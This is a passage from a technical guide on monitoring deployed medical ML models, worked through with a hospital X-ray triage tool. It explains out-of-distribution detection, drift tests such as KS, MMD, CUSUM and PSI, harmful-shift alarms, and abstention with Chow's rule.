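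Li and colleagues call this error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot, but the rest of their result does not depend on this claim. When they limited the Mahalanobis distance to the combinations of features that best separated a particular unfamiliar set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive cannot know which features to use.

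A model can also be unsure about an ordinary input, so low confidence is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks are less certain about them. Scores based on the logits distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the hospital, a film with a faint shadow might get a probability of 55% even though the training data contained many like it, while a film of a new infection might get 97%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the logit-based scores let through over 60% of unfamiliar ones (the FPR@95), on average across 14 networks.

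The researchers also tested common remedies:

- **Several models.** Developers can train several models and treat disagreement as a warning. As the training data grows, however, the models agree more, including on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Practice on strange images.** Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images helped it detect most kinds of new object. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures.
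- **An "other" class.** The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It could then identify bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

A model of the training data estimates p(x), the probability of seeing a given film in that data, but a low p(x) does not by itself show that the film comes from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it does depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x). A film of a rare but known condition has a low p(x), yet it may be just as rare elsewhere. To calculate the ratio, developers would need to know what films from elsewhere look like.

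Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 other settings. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

Some reported failures, however, come only from errors in the test. A detector for scanned documents got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, when Balachandran used memos as the unfamiliar class. The model had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. Once Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A very poor or very good score is a reason for a buyer to ask exactly which data the developer used to fit the detector.

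### Better scores in 2026

Researchers have kept improving the scores. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses a part of the features that the classifier makes little use of. Only the part of the feature vector z that points along the weights for the answer the model scores highest affects that answer's logit. CORE separates this part from the remainder, written z⊥.

They found that the remainders of familiar images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of unfamiliar images usually do not. CORE measures the angle between a new image's remainder and the average direction for its predicted class, μ⊥:

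m(x) = cos(z⊥, μ⊥)

It then puts m and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. An image can therefore get a low total either because it matches no answer well or because its remainder points in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores on five combinations of network and training data, each with eight sets of unfamiliar images. CORE had the highest average AUROC, at 0.849, against 0.836 for the next best and 0.792 for the maximum softmax probability. It was also more consistent. The k-nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.815 with one network but only 0.448 with another, where it was limited to 1% of the training images for comparison. With all the training images, it scored 0.778.

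CORE's average FPR@95 was still 59.2%. If it performed the same way on the hospital's films, it would catch about 4 of the 10 films outside the conditions and stop the same 50 ordinary ones. The tests used everyday photographs, so the figure can't be used to predict performance on X-rays. CORE also lost accuracy when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' argument. They are right that no general detector can be relied on to recognise every new kind of input. But a detector that stops four in ten of the films outside the conditions may still be worth having if the false alarms take little effort to handle.

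### Detecting failures

The best reply to Li and colleagues is to switch from detecting unfamiliar inputs to failure detection, which means identifying the inputs on which a particular model will make an error, wherever they come from. A hospital needs to stop the films that the tool gets wrong, even if they look familiar, and has no reason to stop an unfamiliar film that the tool reads correctly.

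Dario and colleagues call such inputs "out of model scope", following work by Guérin and colleagues, who argued that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the written limits. The second used the four image measurements from the German air-taxi project. To detect signs of failure, the third recorded the ranges of certain values inside the network during correct detections and rejected pictures whose values fell outside those ranges.

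The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures. The last column below, derived from the researchers' figures, gives the error rate on the pictures that each monitor let through.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Correct answers stopped | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Written limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image measurements | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
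| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Written limits and internal values | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together stopped about half of all errors, but they also rejected 41% of the pictures, and rejecting 41% at random would have stopped 41% of the errors. The monitor of internal values was much more selective than the others, which supports the case for failure detection. Even so, none of the combinations made the remaining answers much more reliable. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

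A written limit protects users only if the model gets worse beyond it. The check on limits did little here because the network made errors on about 22% of the pictures outside the limits and 20% of those inside. Similar limits made a large difference in the German flights, where the team had flown far enough outside them for performance to collapse.

The results changed when the researchers altered the pictures with noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures. The monitor of internal values stopped only 6% of these errors, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. The monitor that used image measurements stopped every picture, but it also stopped nearly every picture with light noise, about two-thirds of which the network would have handled correctly. With a medium level of one type of blur, these two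 monitors each caught only about 16% of the errors.

A hospital could also predict the size of the risk instead of giving a yes or no. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues that estimates a model's expected error from several familiarity scores. The hospital could withhold an answer when the estimated error is above a set limit, or when the model's own confidence is below one.

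Failure detectors learn from known failures, which mostly come from ordinary cases. The X-ray tool makes 100 errors a day on ordinary films, so the hospital could soon collect thousands of examples, but it would have very few from a scanner that arrived last week. A failure detector can be least reliable when conditions have just changed, so it must be used alongside the cruder input checks.

### Matching the check to the departure

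Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested how well detectors could spot several kinds of input that differed from a chest X-ray model's training data. The model had learned to recognise ten conditions on frontal films. Many detectors could identify unrelated images, such as photographs and X-rays of hands, and many did well on chest films of the wrong type, such as side views. No detector was consistently better than guessing on frontal films showing a condition missing from the training data, such as a collapsed lung.

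The networks in that study are old, and larger ones are better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. But a new disease on an otherwise normal X-ray film is a case much like the dogs among the cats, because the unfamiliar image looks similar to familiar ones. Even the newest scores for detecting unfamiliar images still do worst in such cases.

Developers can often build a better check for a departure from the design conditions if they can name it in advance. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the best detector on average was a simple classifier trained on both acceptable and unacceptable images. The hospital can catch side views even more easily by reading the view recorded in the file. An image classifier would still be useful as a second check, since a technician may select the wrong view in the menu.

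| Departure | Suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Child's film, side view or unlisted scanner | Rule based on the file's data | Missing or wrong entries |
| Dark or blurred film, dirty or failing sensor | Image measurements and equipment status | Misses faults that affect none of the measurements |
| Unrelated image, such as a hand | Familiarity score | False alarms on ordinary films |
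| Departure with known examples | Classifier trained on those examples | Misses departures that look different |
| Ordinary values in an unusual combination | Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | Depends on what the features record |
| Familiar film that the tool misreads | Failure detector | Weak after a sudden change |
| New disease that looks like a known one | Radiologist's reading | Depends on the radiologist recognising it |
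| Change in the share of urgent films | Test on a batch of films | Needs many films |
| Use of the tool to send patients home | Reading log and staff supervision | Logs do not record why someone opened a film |

Dario and colleagues apply the written limits first, then the image measurements, and look at the network's internal values last. The first two checks don't require running the model. At the hospital, this order would also give staff a more useful explanation, because a technician can tell what to do next from "patient under 18" or "film too dark" but not from a Mahalanobis distance of 80.

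## Detecting gradual and sudden change in the stream of cases

To detect a change such as a fall in the share of urgent films, the hospital has to compare groups of cases, because checks on single films cannot show it. For example, it can compare this week's films with those from a period when tests showed that the tool worked.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

The hospital can monitor the films, the X-ray tool's answers or its errors. It has the films and answers immediately, but it can count errors only after someone establishes the correct answers. Radiologists read every film the same day, so the hospital could know the tool's errors by that evening, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

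A long delay in getting labels can make error monitoring useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when a model's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, drops by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the detector reacted soon after the simulated model began to deteriorate. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never reacted before the simulation ended.

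Monitoring inputs and outputs is faster but can miss concept drift, as when a new guideline changes which collapsed lungs are judged urgent. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. Hospitals and suppliers therefore have to choose a method themselves.

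A monitor can combine several signals that are available quickly. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) describes one for chest X-ray models that tracks patient and scanner data, image pixels and the model's outputs, without needing the correct diagnoses. The test used public X-ray collections and simulated changes.

### Comparing two batches

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one measurement, such as brightness, between an old batch and a new one. Let F(z) be the share of films with a value of z or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two batches:

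Z = max_z |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 30% of the reference films have a brightness of 100 or less, compared with 42% of today's films, and the gap is smaller at every other level. Then Z, the largest gap, is 0.12. With n reference films and m films from today, chance alone produces a Z above about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) only 5% of the time. For 10,000 reference films and 1,000 from today, that limit is 0.045, so brightness has almost certainly changed.

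Testing each measurement separately can miss a change in how they vary together. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them at once. It uses a similarity score κ that is close to 1 for two films with nearly the same features and close to 0 for very different ones:

κ(x, x′) = e^(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

MMD² = mean κ(old, old′) + mean κ(new, new′) − 2 × mean κ(old, new)

If both batches come from the same source, films from different batches are on average as similar as films from the same batch, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the software shuffles the films between the batches many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled results, the software reports a change.

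MMD becomes slow with large batches and is less likely to detect a change when each case consists of thousands of pixels. Developers therefore reduce each image to a few numbers first. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered by adding noise, removing classes and making other changes. The best method overall used the outputs of a classifier trained on the task. This is convenient for a hospital, because its tool already produces those outputs.

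### Counting the flags

The simplest output to monitor is the number of films that get each answer. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the expected counts E:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the emergency department, the X-ray tool normally flags 180 of 1,000 films a day. If the share of urgent films falls from 10% to 2%, it flags about 116. X² is then 64²/180 + 64²/820, or about 28, whereas it would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. Comparing the drop with the standard error leads to the same conclusion. If each film has an 18% chance of being flagged, the daily count has a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.18 × 0.82), or about 12, so a drop of 64 is more than five standard errors.

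A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the share of urgent films falls to 8%, the tool flags 164 a day. That is 1.3 standard errors below normal, which happens by chance on about one day in ten. Over a week, the total falls from 1,260 to 1,148. The weekly standard error is 32, so the drop is 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

The count alone is not enough to determine why it fell. The tool would also flag 116 films if the share of urgent films stayed at 10% but the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 26%.

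| Films per day | 2% urgent, 90% sensitivity | 10% urgent, 26% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 116 | 116 |
| Urgent among the flagged | 18 | 26 |
| Urgent among the 884 unflagged | 2 | 74 |

To tell these apart, the hospital needs correct answers, especially for the unflagged films. About 16% of flagged films are urgent in one case and 22% in the other, a difference that could easily fail to show up in one day's films. But a random sample of 100 unflagged films would usually contain no urgent ones in the first case and about eight in the second.

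Another common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which Health IT Answers' *Detecting Model Drift in Healthcare AI* recommends for quantifying change over time. It divides cases into bands and compares the share in each band now, a, with the expected share, e:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Lenders commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The PSI for the drop from 180 flags to 116 is only 0.03, with flagged and unflagged films as the two bands. This counts as stable under the lenders' rule, although the share of urgent films has fallen by four-fifths. PSI measures the size of a change but does not reflect the number of cases behind it. A hospital that uses it should set its own limits by calculating the PSI for changes that would matter.

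### Reference periods, windows and false alarms

The result also depends on which old films the hospital uses for comparison. Comparing new films with the developer's test set shows whether they differ from the films the tool was shown to work on. Comparing them with films from the hospital's own first weeks of use shows whether anything has changed since then, but if the tool worked badly from the start, its poor performance will look normal. Because pneumonia is more common in winter, the hospital may also want to compare January with the previous January.

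A reference that moves forward each week can hide a slow change. Suppose the share of films flagged urgent falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. Over 40 weeks it drops from 10% to 2%, but each week's total is only about 11 flags lower than the last, well within the usual variation. The hospital should therefore keep at least one fixed reference.

Choosing the window, the period whose cases are tested together, involves a similar choice. A week of films can reveal a small change, but if the tool fails on Monday, the hospital should not have to wait until Sunday for an alarm. A long average can also hide short disruptions. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Its AUC was 0.646 overall but fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather. The hospital can run a daily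 test for large changes alongside a weekly one for small changes.

Every extra test adds false alarms. If the hospital tests 50 features each day at the 5% level, it will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day on average. If the features vary independently, at least one will raise a false alarm on 92% of days. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* shows the same problem with a fixed limit on how far each of 22 features could move before triggering an alert. Chance produced alerts before any change had begun, and the alerts did not follow the size of the change.

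The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each feature gets a limit of 0.1%. This holds the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% or less. But the hospital repeats the tests every day, so it could still get about 18 false alarms a year.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids the choice of a single window by adding up deviations from day to day. To detect a fall in the X-ray tool's daily flags x, the hospital could calculate:

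S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + μ − k − x_t)

Here μ is the normal count of 180, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. k is usually half the change the hospital wants to detect, so it is 8 for a fall to 164. The sum S rises when the count is below 172 and falls when it is above, but never goes below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h, here 50.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
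|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 168 | 160 | 171 | 158 | 165 | 162 | 163 |
| S | 4 | 16 | 17 | 31 | 38 | 48 | 57 |

None of these counts is two standard errors below normal, but together they trigger an alarm on the seventh day. A sudden fall to 116 flags would usually trigger it on the first day.

As *KAISEN* (2026) explains, statisticians describe such charts by the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. With these settings, the X-ray chart would raise a false alarm about once in three years and detect a fall to 164 in about a week. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. These figures assume that the counts vary only as much as they would if the films were independent. Real counts also vary with weekends and seasons, so the hospital should set h using its own records.

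In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM charts to monitor two commercial chest X-ray tools, which they ran on past films from two National Health Service trusts in Britain. For each film, they estimated the probability p of a positive finding from the patient's age and sex, so that a run of older patients would not look like a change in the software. The charts accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive finding had doubled or halved. In the chart for doubled odds, a positive finding adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the sum and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + p), so an unexpected finding counts for more than an expected one. The researchers simulated 5,000 stable histories for each finding to set a limit with a false-alarm probability of about 5%.

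The tools reported most findings at a stable rate across the 898 films from the first trust. One tool began to report more of one kind of lung opacity and fewer of two changes in the aorta, and the other began to report more masses in the centre of the chest. Neither supplier had updated its software. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts they ran, so some of these changes may be due to chance. They could not report the same analysis for the second trust because the monitoring platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

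Small groups cause false alarms too. Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in AUC between men and women for a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care in Bern, Switzerland. In early 2026 the difference reached 0.311 in one 18-day period, and the CUSUM crossed its warning limit but soon fell back, which suggests that the period contained too few patients.

### Harmful and harmless change

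A real change can be an improvement. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) monitored software that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where suppliers often update their products without notice. The monitor detected a change after one update. The new drafts were more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or remove irrelevant content.

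Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change does harm, not on whether it is a covariate or a label shift. A model that separates two groups well may keep doing so when either kind of shift occurs. They therefore test the model's error directly. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the test raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that:

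error in use > error in testing + ε

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where L_t is a lower bound on the error in use that holds at all times t simultaneously, and U is an upper bound on the error in testing. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ, a level the user chooses, however often anyone checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data, so someone who checks it every day will eventually see a false alarm even if nothing changes.

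Suppose the X-ray tool got 10% of 10,000 test films wrong. One standard formula for the upper bound, allowing a 2.5% chance that it is too low, gives:

U = 0.10 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 11.4%

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm limit is 16.4%. If sensitivity fell to 26%, the tool would make 74 + 90 = 164 errors a day, an error rate of 16.4%. Because this rate is almost exactly at the limit, an alarm could take years, even though the tool would be missing about three-quarters of urgent patients. Most films are not urgent, so a large fall in sensitivity causes a much smaller rise in the overall error rate.

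The hospital should test the miss rate among urgent films instead. The method also works with a fixed limit, so the hospital could use its existing limit of 15%. A miss rate of 74% would trigger an alarm within a day. Confirming a rise to 20% would take at least two or three days of urgent films, and longer if the bound has to hold every time the hospital checks.

Whether a change counts as harmful therefore depends on the measure. When the share of urgent films falls to 2%, the overall error stays at 10% and the miss rate does not change, so both tests would classify the shift as harmless. However, only one flag in six is then genuine, which a radiologist may consider harmful.

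Another weakness is that the error is averaged over the whole period of use. If the tool misses 10% of urgent films for 100 days and then 20%, the average does not pass 15% for another 100 days. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This changes the guarantee from a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay in detection is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

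### A few true labels and many model-made ones

Right answers are expensive when an expert has to supply them. Another model can label many more cases cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the expert's labels to correct those mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

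error = error by model labels on the many cases + (true error − error by model labels) on the few cases

Suppose a second model labels 1,500 films, and the X-ray tool is wrong on 12% of them according to those labels. Radiologists and the second model both label another 100 films from the same stream. The tool is wrong on 13% of these by the radiologists' labels but 9% by the second model's. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by 4 percentage points, and adding these to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

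The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the second model is. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the lower bound rises sooner. A weight, η, reduces the influence of the model-made labels when they are unreliable. The alarm rule and its guarantee are the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

The researchers tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task, they gradually added noise until the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. In a second task, they had a small language model answer questions and gave it harder ones from step 200.

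| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm in the image task. In the question task, a better labelling model led to earlier alarms. With a fixed weight, the alarm came on average at step 528 with the weakest labelling model and step 461 with the strongest. Adjusting the weight from past data lowered these averages to 509 and 450.

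The gain is useful but modest, since the image monitor still needed about 160 true labels after the error had passed the limit. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in most of their experiments, and a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

Labelling models can also change when their suppliers update them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends rescoring a fixed set of cases and also having clinicians review new ones, because old cases cannot show whether the labelling model is still reliable on current ones. Zhang and colleagues' method already guards against this problem because it uses new true labels to measure the labelling model's bias at every step.

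The experts' labels must also be independent of the tool. At the second trust in the study by Luis and colleagues, four trainee radiologists' odds of accepting the software's output rose by about 8% with each of ten sessions. They may have learned to trust it appropriately or begun to rely on it too much, but the study had no correct answers to compare against, so it could not show which. If the hospital's radiologists see the tool's flag before they decide whether a film is urgent, their labels may make the tool look better than it is.

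### A new test kit at Clalit

Monitoring the model's errors would have been too slow at Clalit Health Services, the Israeli provider whose laboratory test changed. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year. Nurses follow up with those at highest risk. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and tested it on the following year's data.

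In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in the values of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when tissue is damaged. An investigation found that the laboratory had switched to a new LDH test kit in March. The model used each patient's most recent result, so the distribution changed gradually as patients had new tests. Complete outcomes for predictions made in March 2023 would not have been available until March 2024.

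The effect on patients would have been small. Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and more than 1 point for about 1%. LDH had little influence on this model, and the same shift in a more important input could have done more damage. The input monitor detected the change within months, but finding the cause required an investigation and measuring the harm required a simulation.

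### One hospital or many

A supplier whose tool runs at several hospitals can monitor each one separately or pool their data. Suppose ten hospitals each use the X-ray tool on 1,000 films a day. If the share of urgent films falls to 2% at one of them, the pooled count drops from 1,800 flags to 1,736, which is only 1.7 standard errors, compared with more than five at the hospital itself. If the share falls to 8% at all ten, the pooled count drops by 160, or 4.2 standard errors, while each hospital's count drops by only 1.3 standard errors.

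Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared the two approaches in a simulation. Their model uses breast scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a tumour. They divided its outputs among four sites, inserted artificial changes and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with five choices of data and reference. The F1 score in the last column combines precision (the share of alarms that were genuine) and sensitivity (the share of changed batches that the monitor detected).

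| Monitoring | Reference | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Test data from all sites | 0.912 | 0.551 | 0.671 |
| Per site | Test data from all sites | 0.632 | 0.901 | 0.723 |
| Per site | The site's own test data | 0.746 | 0.862 | 0.774 |
| Per site | The site's first batch in use | 0.756 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Per site | Data from all sites, gradually replaced by the site's own | 0.713 | 0.818 | 0.743 |

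Monitoring each site separately detected more changes than central monitoring, and it worked best when the site had its own reference data. Central monitoring missed nearly half the changes but raised the fewest false alarms, so a hospital with little time to investigate might prefer it. The differences in F1 are small compared with the variation between simulations (standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.37). The whole reference set contained only 235 cases, and two sites had 11 and 14.

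Rafael-Palou and colleagues also calculate the share of sites that have an alarm at the same time, which helps to find the cause. If the X-ray tool began flagging fewer cases at all ten hospitals on the same morning, the supplier should suspect its own software before it suspects the scanners.

### After an alarm

Staff must first find out what changed. They can check for missing data and software updates, then break the results down by scanner, department and date. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. An expert then labels the cases the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and staff check whether the tool gets them right. These cases show what has changed, and the tool's accuracy on them gives an early indication of whether the change is harmful.

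All of this requires records. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log of every use of a medical model, including its version, inputs, output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. In Bern, such a log showed that patients could get a low risk score for circulatory failure just because their blood lactate had not been tested recently, a problem that staff at the bedside could not see. Among patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the latest lactate test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

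While the investigation continues, the hospital can restrict the tool. If the problem is confined to one scanner, the tool can label that scanner's films "not assessed" and continue assessing the rest. The Bern team similarly stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour after admission, when they were already watching the patient closely, after the log showed that 16.5% of the model's alarms came in that hour.

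Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing how it ranks cases. If only the share of urgent films has changed, from p to p′, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

If the share of urgent films falls from 10% to 2%, the odds for each film are multiplied by 0.18, so a score of 50% becomes about 16%. This correction would not help if sensitivity had collapsed, because the tool would no longer reliably rank urgent films above the others. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive and alerts staff when the two diverge. Its developers consider this better than recalibrating on a fixed schedule, which research has found inefficient and sometimes harmful.

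If the relationship between films and correct answers has changed, the developer has to retrain the model on new cases and test it again. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of these methods, covers retraining and techniques that adapt a model while it is in use. At Clalit, a simpler remedy would be to convert the new LDH values to the old scale and leave the model unchanged.

The hospital should decide in advance when it will withdraw the tool. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer model that may stay in use only if its AUC remains within 0.10 of the validated figure, overall and for each patient group. A clear limit prevents arguments after an alarm. However, 0.10 is generous because it would let a model's AUC fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

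Withdrawing a tool can also do harm. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model for US veterans, reports that the FDA and the White House (in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights) have called for monitoring that identifies the causes of a decline, partly so that health systems do not abandon a model prematurely. Suppose all 1,000 of the day's films are waiting at once. An urgent film is on average about 500th in the queue without the tool and about 140th when the tool works normally. If sensitivity fell to 26%, the average would be about 430th, still slightly better than with no tool. But the 74 urgent films that the tool missed would be about 560th on average, later than with no tool.

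## Withholding an answer and passing the case to a person

On an ordinary day the X-ray tool gets 100 films wrong, and its confidence is low on many of them. It could avoid some of these errors by giving no answer. Researchers call this abstention, or deferral if the case then goes to a person or another system. How much it helps depends on where the developer sets the confidence cut-off and what people do with the cases they receive.

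### When withholding costs less than answering

Suppose each error costs 1 and each withheld answer costs c. If the model's preferred answer is right with probability p_max, answering costs 1 − p_max on average. The system should therefore withhold its answer when:

1 − p_max ≥ c, or p_max ≤ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. With two possible answers, the X-ray tool would flag a film if the probability that it is urgent is above 80%, leave it unmarked below 20%, and withhold an answer in between. If c were above 0.5, it would never withhold an answer, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time. The cost can vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital might set a higher c at night, when only one radiologist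 is on duty.

In practice, a missed urgent film costs more than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm wastes three minutes, a quick look at a withheld film takes one minute, and the hospital considers a miss as bad as losing 100 minutes. For a film that is urgent with probability p, the average costs are:

| Action | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Flag the film | 3 × (1 − p) |
| Leave it unmarked | 100 × p |
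| Withhold the answer | 1 |

The tool should leave the film unmarked if p is below 1%, flag it if p is above 67%, and otherwise withhold an answer. If a withheld film took three minutes, as long as a false alarm, withholding would never be worthwhile, because flagging the film would never take longer. Withholding therefore helps a triage tool only if staff can deal with withheld films faster than with flagged ones.

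*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. However, errors in the estimated probabilities matter only when they change whether the model answers. With c = 0.2, a model that gives 99% when the true probability is 90% is still right to answer, but one that gives 85% when the true probability is 75% answers when it should not. Since models can also be very confident about unfamiliar inputs, a confidence cut-off cannot replace input rules and familiarity scores.

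### The risk-coverage curve

Developers can try several cut-offs on films with known answers, so that they don't have to rely on the stated probabilities. Coverage is the share of films that the tool answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those films. Suppose the hospital has 700 films that nobody used to train the tool or choose the cut-offs.

| Minimum confidence | Films answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
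|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 100% | 70 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| 70% | 600 | 86% | 33 | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 500 | 71% | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 350 | 50% | 6 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 200 | 29% | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To choose a point on it, the hospital can check how often the tool was wrong on the films between neighbouring rows. Raising the minimum confidence from 70% to 80% withholds answers on another 100 films, 18 of which the tool got wrong. Raising it again to 90% withholds 150 more, of which the tool got only nine (6%) wrong. If an error is ten times as bad as a withheld answer, the first increase is worthwhile and the second is not. This is Chow's rule again, using counted errors instead of stated probabilities.

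The hospital could instead choose its cut-offs based on its workload. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, chose the cut-offs that gave the highest combined accuracy of people and model while keeping the share of deferred cases below a limit.

At the 80% cut-off, the X-ray tool would withhold its answer on about 286 of the 1,000 daily films. Those films would include about 79 of the tool's 100 daily errors, leaving about 21 among the rest. But the radiologists can prioritise only 220 films a day, and they also have the flagged films to read. The hospital could place films without an answer behind the flagged ones and ahead of the unmarked ones, or it could use the 70% cut-off, which would withhold answers on about 143 films a day but leave more errors among the rest.

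### Certifying a cut-off

Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of at most 5% on the films that the tool answers. The observed 3% at the 80% cut-off could be partly luck. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur 5% of the time. For k errors in n answered films, it is the value u that solves:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

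Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i films from n. With no errors, the equation reduces to the one behind the 3/n rule. With 15 errors in 500 films, u is about 4.6%, so the tool meets the target. With 20 errors, the observed rate of 4% is still below the target, but u is about 5.8% and the tool fails. The tool can make at most 16 errors and still pass.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends this calculation to several cut-offs. For each one, the method calculates a p-value, the highest chance of seeing so few errors if the true selective risk were above the target. For 15 errors in 500 films the p-value is about 2%, and for 20 errors it is about 18%. A p-value below 5% is enough to certify a single cut-off.

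Testing five cut-offs gives five chances for one to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 1% for each. The 80% cut-off would then fail, and the hospital would have to use the 90% cut-off, at which the system answers for only half the films.

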